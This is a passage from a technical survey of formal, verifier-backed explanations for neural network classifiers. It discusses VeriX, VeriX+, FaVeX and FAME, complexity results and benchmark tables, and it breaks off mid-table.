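Attacks are much faster than proofs, but whether they are enough to compute explanations on their own depends on the kind of explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva give two simple algorithms built around a routine that decides whether a flip exists when certain features are fixed. Both algorithms assume that the routine is always right, and an attack that misses a flip affects each algorithm differently.

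The standard procedure for finding a sufficient set frees features one at a time. If an attack misses a flip, the procedure frees a feature that it should have kept fixed, and the final set may no longer guarantee the decision. The procedure for finding a contrastive set starts with every feature free and fixes one at a time, as long as a flip still exists. A missed flip then only leaves an unnecessary feature free, so the final set may be larger than necessary, but an altered input still proves that it is contrastive. Attacks can therefore safely produce contrastive sets, but not sufficient ones.

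The same asymmetry affects attempts to score explanations by attack. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) take an explanation that divides the features into relevant and irrelevant ones and attack each group while holding the other fixed. For each group, they look for the smallest perturbation that flips the decision. In a good explanation, this perturbation is small for the supposedly relevant features and large for the supposedly irrelevant ones.

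This approach avoids a bias in older tests, which "remove" a feature by setting it to a reference value such as black. Setting a pixel to black hardly changes it if it was already dark, so these tests can favour explanations that miss a dark dog. If a method only ranks features, Hsieh and colleagues treat the top K as relevant and repeat the test for different values of K.

Both distances are upper bounds, because the attack may have missed a closer flip. This matters little for the relevant features, since a flip at a small distance proves that changing them can alter the decision, and the true distance can only be smaller. For the irrelevant features, however, the claim is that no nearby flip exists, and an upper bound cannot support that.

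The toy classifier from the first section shows how large the error can be. It outputs 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1), the explanation is {x₁}, and distance is the largest change to any feature. Lowering x₁ to just under 0.5 flips the decision, so the first distance is 0.5. With x₁ fixed, the decision flips once x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4, which requires raising both by just over 1. An attack that moved only x₂ would have to raise it by just over 2, so it would give a distance of 2 instead of 1. Anyone who trusted that figure would wrongly conclude that x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant at a budget of 1.5.

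Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers could supply the missing lower bounds, but they use only projected gradient descent because verifiers are slow and their bounds are often much looser. They also construct new explanations by adding features one at a time to improve these distances. Choosing features to maximise the second distance adds a risk that the search will favour sets on which the attack happens to perform badly. They are right to include "loosely" when they describe the resulting explanations as "loosely necessary and sufficient".

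In an earlier proposal, *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018) gave each feature its own range and looked for the largest set of ranges within which the decision never changes. Features with narrow ranges count as important. If this condition held exactly, the ranges would be a certificate with a separate limit for each feature. But to make the problem solvable, they treated the network as linear near the input, and in their image experiments they also allowed some violations of the condition.

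In a test on 200 animal photographs, turning low-scoring pixels grey changed few decisions, even with half the pixels masked. This is encouraging evidence about the pixel ranking, but the test used only one replacement colour at a time (black and white gave similar results), not every allowed combination of colours.

### How often heuristic explanations fail a formal check

Researchers can also use a solver to check whether a set of features proposed by another tool, such as Anchors, is sufficient. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that the inventors of Anchors define an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But Anchors supports that claim by random sampling, which can miss a small region where the decision flips.

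*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports such a check for boosted trees, a kind of tree ensemble, on five tabular datasets. It covers Anchors and LIME. LIME fits a simple model around the input and uses that model's coefficients as importance scores. The user sets how many features LIME returns, so its output can also serve as a proposed explanation. The table gives the share of "optimistic" explanations, the paper's term for those whose chosen features do not guarantee the decision.

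| Dataset | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| compas | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| german | 99.7% | 85.3% |

The failure rate depends heavily on the dataset. Anchors, a later method meant to improve on LIME, fails more often than LIME on four of the five datasets. Even a sufficient explanation may include unnecessary features. On the german dataset, only 0.1 per cent of LIME's explanations were both sufficient and minimal.

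One objection is that this standard is too strict, because the solver lets the remaining features take any values, including combinations that never occur in reality, such as a husband recorded as unmarried. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) addresses this by adding background knowledge as rules that exclude impossible combinations. The results partly support the objection. Without the rules, about 40 per cent of SHAP's explanations were correct on most datasets. With them, about 80 per cent were correct on the vast majority of datasets, while Anchors typically exceeded 60 per cent and LIME 40 per cent. But on most datasets none of the three methods reached 100 per cent, and most of the correct explanations were still not minimal.

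A second defence of Anchors is that its explanations are meant to hold only with high probability, and it reports an estimate of that probability for each one. But according to *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024), a formal analysis found these estimates unrealistically high.

A more recent check uses neural networks and small budgets. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested Anchors and SIS on 100 images from each of three datasets. SIS is another sampling-based method that looks for sufficient sets of features. One of the datasets, GTSRB, consists of photographs of German traffic signs.

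| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Anchors: sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The check is easier to pass than in the 2019 study because the small budgets let the remaining features move only slightly. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 0.25/255, the same as Durand's smallest. Most explanations still failed. The true failure rates may be somewhat lower, because Bassan and colleagues use a verifier that over-approximates the network's outputs. An explanation can therefore fail the check because its sufficiency could not be proved, even if no flip exists. The percentages do not separate these failures from those where a flip does exist.

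Anchors took about a second per image or less. Bassan and colleagues' own method, which guarantees sufficiency, took an average of 122 seconds on MNIST, nearly 20 minutes on CIFAR-10 and almost three hours on GTSRB. Methods without the guarantee are not always faster, however. SIS took 323 seconds per image on MNIST, more than twice as long as Bassan and colleagues' method.

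## Exact verification: full certificates on small networks

On a small network, a complete verifier can always determine whether a set of features can change without flipping the decision. Each feature then goes either into a set proved irrelevant or into the explanation, with a counterexample that justifies keeping it. VeriX, the procedure behind Durand's stricter notion of explainability, produces such certificates.

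### How VeriX works

VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, applies the one-at-a-time procedure described earlier. For each feature, it uses the verifier Marabou to check whether the decision can flip when that feature and all those already freed may change at once, each by up to ε. If Marabou proves that it can't, VeriX frees the feature. If Marabou finds a flip, VeriX keeps the feature fixed and stores the altered input as a counterexample.

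Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented input of nine features, tested in order from 1 to 9:

| Feature tested | Features already free | Can the decision flip? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | freed |
| 2 | 1 | no | freed |
| 3 | 1, 2 | no | freed |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | fixed |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | fixed |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | no | freed |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | no | freed |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | yes | fixed |
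| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | no | freed |

The explanation is {4, 5, 8}, and the other six features form an irrelevant set.

VeriX never has to return to feature 4. The flip that Marabou found there changed only features 1 to 4, and features 1 to 3 stay free until the end, so the same altered input still rules out freeing feature 4 after features 6, 7 and 9 have become free. One pass is enough to reach an irrelevant set that cannot be enlarged. Huang and colleagues give the general reason, which is that fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. To check that an explanation is minimal, we therefore only need to try removing each feature by itself. For an explanation with 20 features, that takes 20 checks instead of about a million.

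If a query ends without an answer, the explanation is still correct but may be too large. Wu and colleagues limited each query to 300 seconds, so this could happen even with Marabou.

Even with a perfect verifier, the result need not be the smallest explanation or the only one. Boumazouza and colleagues describe a classifier with three features for which {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal explanations. VeriX frees feature 1 and returns {2, 3} if it tests that feature first, but returns {1} if it tests feature 2 first.

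Wu and colleagues therefore test features in order of apparent importance, starting with the least important. They estimate each pixel's importance by setting it to zero or reversing its brightness and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. On the first ten MNIST test images, this order almost always gave smaller explanations than 100 random orders. Boumazouza and colleagues object that the approach is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. The objection concerns only the size of the explanation, since the proof is valid for any order.

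### Results on digits and traffic signs

The main experiments used two very small networks. One classifies MNIST digits with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units each and is right on 92 per cent of test images, which is low for this dataset. The other is a convolutional network with 20 ReLU units. It distinguishes ten kinds of German traffic sign and is right on 94 per cent.

| | MNIST | Traffic signs |
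|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Features per image | 784 | 1,024 |
| Explanation size, sensitivity order | 181 | 357 |
| Explanation size, random order | 294 | 384 |
| Time per image, sensitivity order | 175 s | 854 s |

VeriX proved about 600 pixels jointly irrelevant for an average MNIST digit. By itself, the order in which it checked the pixels changed that number by more than 100.

The budget matters at least as much. For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that some pixels were irrelevant even if they could take any brightness. More pixels became irrelevant as they lowered the budget. At 0.01 all of them were, so the explanation was empty.

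Wu and colleagues also measured how the time per image depends on the network, with a budget of 0.03 throughout:

| Network | ReLU units | MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 20 | 2.7 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Fully connected, larger | 60 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Convolutional | 20 | 83 minutes | 3.6 hours |

Tripling the number of ReLU units roughly quadrupled the running time on MNIST. But the convolutional network, which had a third as many ReLU units as the larger fully connected network, took eight times as long. The number of units therefore predicts running time only roughly.

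### Freeing many features at once

Most of the pixels in these images are irrelevant, so testing them one at a time wastes effort. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of VeriX called VeriX+. It splits the ordered features into two blocks and checks whether the whole first block can change without flipping the decision. If it can, one query frees every feature in the block. Otherwise, VeriX+ keeps splitting the block until it has isolated the features that must stay fixed. For a given order, the explanation is the same as VeriX's, because VeriX would also have freed every feature in such a block.

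This saves time only when the order contains long runs of irrelevant features. On the nine-feature example, VeriX+ needs 9 or 12 queries, depending on whether the larger half of an odd-sized block comes first or last. In the worst case, where no pixel of a 1,024-pixel image can be freed, it needs 1,535 queries instead of 1,024.

VeriX+ also changes the order in which it tests pixels. The old order depends on a single drastic change to each pixel, which may have little to do with the budget. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary within the budget, computes a lower bound on the score of the chosen class, and starts with the pixels for which this bound is highest. Within each query, it checks the most likely rival classes first, because one flip settles the query.

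The table compares the original procedure with VeriX+, using averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those with empty explanations. The budgets are 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other two datasets.

| Network | Size, VeriX | Size, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 180 | 92 s | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 101 | 439 s | 42 s |
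| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 | 334 | 615 s | 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 356 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 466 | 438 s | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 554 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

The new order makes the explanations smaller, and testing blocks provides most of the speed. On the convolutional MNIST network, testing blocks reduced the time to 46 seconds even with the old order.

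The gains are smaller where explanations are large. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the 1,024 pixels remain in the explanation. Wu, Li and colleagues also tried a variant based on an older algorithm, QuickXplain, which also tests the second block when the first one fails. It usually gives slightly smaller explanations but takes longer. It needed an average of 985 queries per image on the CIFAR-10 network, nearly one per pixel, compared with 211 on the convolutional MNIST network.

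Bassan and Katz's 2023 paper, *Towards Formal XAI*, also reduces the number of queries, by grouping features into bundles that the procedure frees or fixes as a whole. For example, if we divide a digit image into 49 squares of 16 pixels, the loop needs only 49 queries. The freed squares still form a proved irrelevant set, and a few squares are easier to understand than scattered pixels. But a single pixel that matters keeps all 16 pixels in its square in the explanation, whereas VeriX+ would split the square.

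The same paper estimates how far an explanation is from the smallest one. In the lecture slides *Formal XAI*, Bassan describes the result as a provable approximation. The hitting-set theorem shows how such a bound can work. Suppose a verifier finds 12 pixels that can each flip the decision alone. Every explanation must contain all 12, so an explanation with 15 pixels is at most three pixels larger than the smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues consider Bassan and Katz's method significantly slower than VeriX+.

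### Where exact verification stops

The networks in Wu and colleagues' timing experiments had between 20 and 60 ReLU units. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) put the limit in the same range, saying that exact explanations are hard to compute beyond "tens of non-linear activations" unless the input has few features. They found that on networks with hundreds of thousands of units, even one counterexample can be infeasible to find. Without a counterexample, a verifier cannot show that a feature must stay in the explanation.

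Other tests of VeriX are consistent with this. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on networks with 200 units per hidden layer and let freed features take any value. VeriX failed on most of the image tasks but did well on medical datasets. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and varied the size of the MNIST images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels. VeriX's running time rose steeply with image size, because each pixel adds a query, but only moderately with the number of layers.

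Computing an exact explanation can be almost instant when there are few features. On the tabular datasets described earlier, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a minimal sufficient set in 0.24 seconds on average, even though their networks had slightly more ReLU units than the smallest MNIST network.

Verifiers have improved far more than these limits suggest. According to Bassan's slides, they could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million in 2023–2025. But some of the tools listed there are incomplete, and a robustness test makes only one query per image and can leave some undecided. An exact explanation may need hundreds of queries and an answer to each. The queries also tend to get harder as VeriX frees more features, because the smallest margin shrinks towards zero, where loose bounds are least likely to give an answer.

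### Why certificates are expensive

Whether the decision can flip is a question in the complexity class NP, which means that a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof is an altered input that flips the decision. Certifying irrelevance requires showing that no such input exists, and this complementary problem may have no short proof.

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains why exact verification can be slow. Once we know which ReLU units pass their input through and which output zero, the network is linear and the question is easy. But n units allow 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and about a billion billion for 60. Solvers avoid checking most of them. Reluplex, an early solver, first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves the linear part. The bounds it obtains often show that a unit can behave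 in only one way, which halves the number of remaining combinations. This was enough to verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. However, it isn't guaranteed to eliminate enough combinations on every query, and VeriX may need a separate query for each feature.

Deciding whether a feature is logically relevant is harder still. As shown earlier, feature i is relevant exactly when there is a set of features I such that no change to I alone flips the decision, but some change to I and i together does. A solver must search the possible sets, and checking even one of them requires a proof about infinitely many inputs. Problems of this form, "is there a set such that for all changes...", belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder than NP.

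Huang and colleagues place relevance for neural networks in this class. They also cite a proof that, for classifiers written as an OR of ANDs, relevance is as hard as any problem in the class. Small ReLU networks can compute such formulas on yes-or-no features, so an efficient algorithm for networks in general is unlikely. Relevance remains NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class.

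By contrast, one query is enough to determine whether a feature is in *every* explanation, and a completed VeriX run proves that the features it kept are relevant. It remains hard to decide whether a freed feature is in some other explanation.

Listing all the explanations would answer that, but there may be too many. In Huang and colleagues' earlier example, the classifier outputs 1 if at least two of its three features are 1, so an input with all three at 1 has three minimal explanations, one for each pair. If the classifier instead requires at least 11 of 21 features to be 1, an input with every feature at 1 has 352,716 minimal explanations. If it requires at least 21 of 41, there are about 269 billion. A single ReLU unit can compute this kind of classifier, so even a small network can have a very long list of explanations.

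### Which explanation problems are tractable

Finding the smallest explanation is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, trace this result to a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues, which also showed that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees. The smallest contrastive set is easier to find: it takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-hard for networks. (Polynomial time means that the cost grows moderately with the size of the problem.)

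Their own results concern a weaker requirement, that the decision stays the same with at least a given probability when the other features are drawn at random. Although this requirement is weaker, it makes explanations for a single input harder to compute, because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability.

Suppose two features each have the value 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A classifier answers "yes" if both are 1 or neither is, and the input to be explained is (1, 1). With nothing fixed, the answer is "yes" with probability 5/9. Fixing either feature at 1 lowers the probability to 1/3, and fixing both raises it to 1. If the required probability is 1/2, the empty explanation is enough. But a procedure that starts with both features fixed and tries to drop one at a time won't find it, because dropping either feature lowers the probability to 1/3.

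Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this problem does not arise for global explanations, which use one set of features chosen to work well on average over all inputs, because fixing more features never lowers that average. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, dropping features one at a time gives a minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The same task for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

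The global and single-input problems differ just as much when the goal is to find the smallest contrastive set. If the features are independent, a simple algorithm finds a global contrastive set that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor logarithmic in the dataset's size. For a single input, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even if the dataset has only one point.

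These results do not make VeriX's task easier, because a global explanation gives the features a model relies on in general, whereas VeriX explains one image. Averages over a dataset cover only finitely many inputs, so they can also miss a small region where the decision flips.

### Additive models

Exact explanations become much cheaper if the network has a suitable structure. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

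score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

It outputs "yes" if the score is at least zero. Because the features do not interact, the worst change to each one does not depend on the others, and the total effect on the score is the sum of the individual effects.

Suppose the score is 0.95, and five features can lower it by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 within the budget. Freeing the three weakest lowers the score by at most 0.7, so the decision is safe. Freeing the next as well would bring the total to 1.2 and could flip the decision. The smallest explanation is therefore the two strongest features. If VeriX tested the strongest feature first, it would free that one and have to fix the other four. This explanation would also be minimal, but twice as large.

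*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. For each feature, a verifier narrows down the largest possible drop until the features can be ranked. These queries involve only the small one-feature networks and can run in parallel. A binary search through the ranking then finds the smallest explanation, so the number of queries to the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

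They compared the algorithm with the one-at-a-time loop on three tabular datasets, using a simple order and a sensitivity order for the loop.

| | Breast Cancer | Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, new algorithm | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Size, loop with simple order | 16.6 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Size, loop with sensitivity order | 16.3 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Time, new algorithm | 36 s | 133 s | 318 s |
| Time, loop with simple order | 635 s | 474 s | 146 s |
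| Time, loop with sensitivity order | 637 s | 408 s | 250 s |

The new algorithm is much faster on two datasets but slower on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. Unlike the loop, it guarantees the smallest explanation, even on HELOC.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each one-feature network at sampled points. To test this practice, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller explanations, but a verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of them on Credit and 25 per cent on HELOC. Sampling can miss the point where the score is lowest, even with one feature at a time.

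Additive models cannot represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies models that add terms for small groups of features, and proves that finding the smallest explanation becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even when group size has a fixed limit. The drops no longer simply add up, because two terms that share a feature may be lowest at different values of it.

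One remedy is to let each term choose its own value for a shared feature. In an example from the paper, two terms share feature 2, which can be 0 or 1. Their outputs are −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the score is always 1 and feature 2 is irrelevant. If each term may choose separately, both can output −2, and the total falls to −4, so the method would keep feature 2 unnecessarily. Its explanations are always correct but may be larger than needed. In tests on nine tabular datasets, its explanations were smaller on average than those from both versions of the loop on only four datasets.

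The other remedy restricts the model so that features interact only within small, separate clusters. Treating each cluster as a unit makes the drops add up again, and the algorithm finds the smallest explanation of the original model. Its explanations were the smallest on average on all nine datasets. On HELOC they contained 21 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two versions of the loop, and took about 12 minutes to compute instead of 50 or more.

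Larger groups of interacting features can make the model more accurate, but they make the proofs harder. On a bicycle rental dataset, accuracy rose from 91.6 per cent with pairs of features to 93.0 per cent with groups of up to four. The algorithm solved every case with groups of up to three, but had much more difficulty with groups of four.

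## Approximate verification: partial certificates on larger networks

Exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few dozen ReLU units, and image classifiers often have thousands. For these larger networks, researchers use verifiers that compute guaranteed but loose bounds on the output. Such a verifier can still prove that a set of features is irrelevant, but it rarely shows that the remaining features matter. The resulting explanation therefore mixes features that matter with features whose relevance the verifier could not determine.

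### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation starts from the allowed range of each input feature and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain the value of every unit. Take a network with two features, a and b, two ReLU units, and a margin by which the chosen class leads its only rival:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

On the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 2.5. With a budget of 1, a freed feature can take any value from 0 to 2.

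Suppose we free only a, so b stays at 1. Then a + b lies between 1 and 3, and so does h₁. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. It cannot drop below zero, which proves that a is irrelevant.

If we free both features, h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin is now 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which doesn't settle whether the decision can flip. No allowed change flips it, because the smallest possible margin is 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a = 0, with the highest h₂, which requires a = 2.

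Methods such as CROWN reduce this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs, so that shared terms can partly cancel. Here a + b is never negative, so h₁ is exactly a + b. Since a − b lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU stays on or below the straight line that rises from 0 to 2 over that range, so h₂ is at most (a − b)/2 + 1. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ (a + b) − (a − b)/2 − 1 + 0.5 = a/2 + 3b/2 − 0.5,

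which is at least −0.5. This is an improvement on −1.5, but the question is still undecided.

Splitting the problem into two cases settles it. If a is at least b, then h₂ = a − b and the margin is 2b + 0.5. If a is less than b, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is a + b + 0.5. Both margins are at least 0.5, so both features are irrelevant together. The leading complete verifiers are based on this technique, called branch and bound. They split an uncertain ReLU unit into its two cases, bound each case, and split again where necessary. The number of cases can double with every split, so on large networks De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban stop each query after a fixed time, which leaves some queries undecided even though the verifier is complete in principle.

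### Undecided features accumulate

VeriX-incomplete, Durand's version of the one-at-a-time loop, uses such bounds and keeps every undecided feature fixed. On the toy network, with linear bounds and no splitting, it would free a and leave b undecided. The certificate for a holds, barring rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic. But the explanation {b} is too large, since the true explanation is empty. Durand's attack on all features rules out such cases.

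Nothing later in the loop can undo a certificate. But each freed feature widens the ranges the verifier has to cover, which loosens the bounds, so undecided answers become more common as the loop proceeds.

Durand compared a complete verifier with the incomplete verifier α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them. Both were run on the first 100 MNIST test images, using a small fully connected network from Wu and colleagues, a budget of 0.05 and the same testing order. On average, the complete verifier certified 619 of the 784 pixels as irrelevant, and α-CROWN certified 462. The average explanation therefore nearly doubled with α-CROWN, from 165 pixels to 322. Explanation size also varied more between images, with a standard deviation of 156 pixels instead of 73.

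The exact verifier cannot load Durand's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. On this network, CROWN certified an average of 18 to 40 of the 1,024 pixels at a budget of 4/255, depending on the testing order.

Nearly all the certified pixels come from the beginning of the order. Durand's implementation first looks for a long initial stretch that it can certify at once. It starts with the first half of the order, then adds half of the remaining pixels if the proof succeeds or drops half of the current candidates if it fails. On MNIST, testing the remaining pixels individually afterwards added 46 with the complete verifier but only 5 with α-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 it added between 1 and 6, so Durand skips that stage in the main experiments.

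The linear bounds can also determine the order in which features are tested. Durand computes the bounds once with every feature free, then tests the features with the smallest coefficients first. This order worked best on networks trained for robustness. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it led to 27 certified pixels, compared with 40 for an order based on interval bounds computed separately for each pixel.

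### An incomplete verifier can certify more features

Durand states as a proposition that, in a given testing order, the complete run always certifies everything that the incomplete run does. The MNIST averages fit this, but the three-feature example given earlier contradicts it. That example assumed a verifier that happened to fail on one feature. The following network, which does not come from the thesis, shows that ordinary interval arithmetic can fail in this way:

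score = ReLU(2a + b + c − 2) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(a)

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the decision flips if the score exceeds 0.5. When every feature is either 0 or 1, the decision flips exactly when "a and (b or c)" is true. The input is (0, 0, 0), the budget is 1, and both verifiers test a, then b, then c.

| Feature tested | Complete verifier | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| a | score always 0: freed | score at most 1: undecided |
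| b | flip at a = b = 1: fixed | score always 0: freed |
| c | flip at a = c = 1: fixed | score always 0: freed |
| Certified set | {a} | {b, c} |

The last two terms of the score always cancel, but, as in the earlier example of x − x, interval arithmetic only bounds their difference between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that a is irrelevant. With a fixed at 0, both terms are exactly 0 and b + c − 2 is never positive, so b and c can both vary freely.

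The repeated term is artificial, and linear bounds would cancel it, but the same thing can happen with any verifier that leaves an irrelevant feature undecided early on. Once a is free, neither b nor c can change safely, so the incomplete verifier can free both only because it failed to free a.

The set {b, c} is still irrelevant, so the *largest* irrelevant set for this input has at least two features. But exact VeriX can find a smaller irrelevant set when it processes the features in the same order. A more powerful verifier can therefore produce a larger explanation for a particular image.

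### Letting undecided features vary

FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, treats undecided features differently. It divides the features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved jointly irrelevant;
- counterfactuals, for which it has found a flip;
- unknowns, for which it has found neither a proof nor a flip.

VeriX-incomplete keeps unknown features fixed while it tests the rest, whereas FaVeX lets them vary along with the invariant features, so its search covers a larger region where prediction flips are easier to find. If the verifier is complete, there are no unknown features and the result is an ordinary minimal explanation.

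De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network trained on breast cancer data. They test the nine features in order with a budget of 0.6.

| Feature | Unknowns stay fixed | Unknowns can vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | invariant | invariant |
| 6 | flip found | counterfactual |
| 7 | undecided | unknown |
| 8 | invariant | counterfactual |
| 9 | undecided | counterfactual |

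Feature 8 changes from invariant to counterfactual because feature 7 can now vary at the same time.

FaVeX can rarely add an invariant after the first unknown, because the verifier would have to prove a query in which the unknown features also vary. That proof would show that the unknowns are irrelevant too, which the verifier has just failed to prove for a smaller region. The loss is small in practice because an incomplete verifier certifies few features after its first failures anyway, which is also why Durand could skip the one-at-a-time stage.

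The main test used a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units. Certified training had made the network easier to verify. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds. The table gives averages over only three images per dataset.

| | MNIST, unknowns fixed | MNIST, unknowns free | CIFAR-10, unknowns fixed | CIFAR-10, unknowns free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
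| Invariants | 332 | 327 | 293 | 291 |
| Counterfactuals | 0 | 207 | 0 | 467 |
| Unknowns | 452 | 249 | 731 | 266 |
| Time per image | 4.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

Under the standard definition, hours of computation produced no flips. Letting the unknowns vary produced hundreds of flips in about a quarter to a third of the time, and lost only a few invariants. The pattern was the same on a smaller network with about 25,000 ReLU units, tested on ten images per dataset.

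### What a counterfactual label proves

As shown earlier, a flip proves that a feature is logically relevant if only that feature and features already certified as jointly irrelevant were changed. FaVeX's flips may also change unknown features, so they prove only that at least one of the changed features outside the invariants is relevant, and it may be one of the unknowns.

The breast cancer example contains such a case. The flip found for feature 8 changes only features 1 to 5, 7 and 8. With the unknowns held fixed, the verifier had certified features 1 to 5 and 8 as jointly irrelevant. Together, the two runs prove that feature 7 is logically relevant, because it is the only changed feature outside a certified irrelevant set. They leave open whether feature 8 is relevant, yet De Palma and colleagues consider feature 7 less important than feature 8 because it is merely unknown.

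The example also conflicts with their formal definition, which requires that the verifier cannot certify any further feature together with the invariants, because here it can certify feature 8. Feature 6 does not have this problem. The verifier found its flip before there were any unknowns, so the flip proves that feature 6 is relevant.

In the worst case, changing one unknown feature together with the invariants is enough to flip the decision. A flip then exists for every feature tested afterwards, even one the network ignores completely.

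FaVeX's search method makes its labels more informative than this worst case suggests. If a quick attack fails, FaVeX starts from the altered input that came closest to a flip in the previous search and varies only the new feature. A flip found this way is good evidence that the feature influences the output at those values of the unknowns, but it does not prove that the feature belongs to a minimal explanation.

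A check that takes little compute could identify the flips that do prove relevance. For each flip, we could reset the unknown features to their original values and run the network again. If the decision still flips, the new feature is relevant. Probably few of the flips on the 230,000-unit network would pass, because searching for this kind of flip with the unknown features fixed produced none.

The number of counterfactuals also depends on the testing order and the strength of the search. On CIFAR-10, three orders gave explanations of almost the same size, between 729 and 736 pixels, but labelled 467, 513 and 522 of them as counterfactuals. On MNIST, testing features one at a time with an ordinary search found 142 counterfactuals, compared with 207 for the full algorithm.

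### Where FaVeX saves time

FaVeX also computes standard explanations faster. Like VeriX+, it begins by testing blocks of features, but gives each block query only a tenth of the usual time limit. Once a query on a single feature fails, it tests one feature at a time from then on, because further long runs of irrelevant features are unlikely. It also reuses the ReLU splits from one query as the starting point for the next, because successive queries differ by only one or a few features.

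On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLU units and a budget of 2/255, the one-at-a-time loop took 468 seconds per image, block testing took 198 seconds, and FaVeX took 14 seconds. All three used the same verifier and returned explanations of the same average size.

On the 230,000-unit network, block testing was slower than testing features individually, because explanations there contain most of the pixels and large blocks seldom pass. Reusing splits did not help either, because with so many units, a split useful for one query is unlikely to be useful for the next. The restricted search and the early switch to single features gave most of the remaining savings. On MNIST, FaVeX still needed 74 minutes per image, compared with 133 minutes for the loop that tests features one at a time.

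### One certificate for many features

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees whole groups of features with a single calculation, using the linear bounds as the certificate. For each rival class, the bounds give a guaranteed lead for the chosen class and the most that freeing each feature could reduce it. If the reductions for a set of features add up to no more than the lead over every rival, the whole set is irrelevant. This is the same principle as for additive models, but here the sum bounds the network's output instead of giving it exactly.

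In an example from the paper, the chosen class has a lead of 10 over one rival and 20 over another:

| Feature | Loss against rival 1 | Loss against rival 2 | Larger share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

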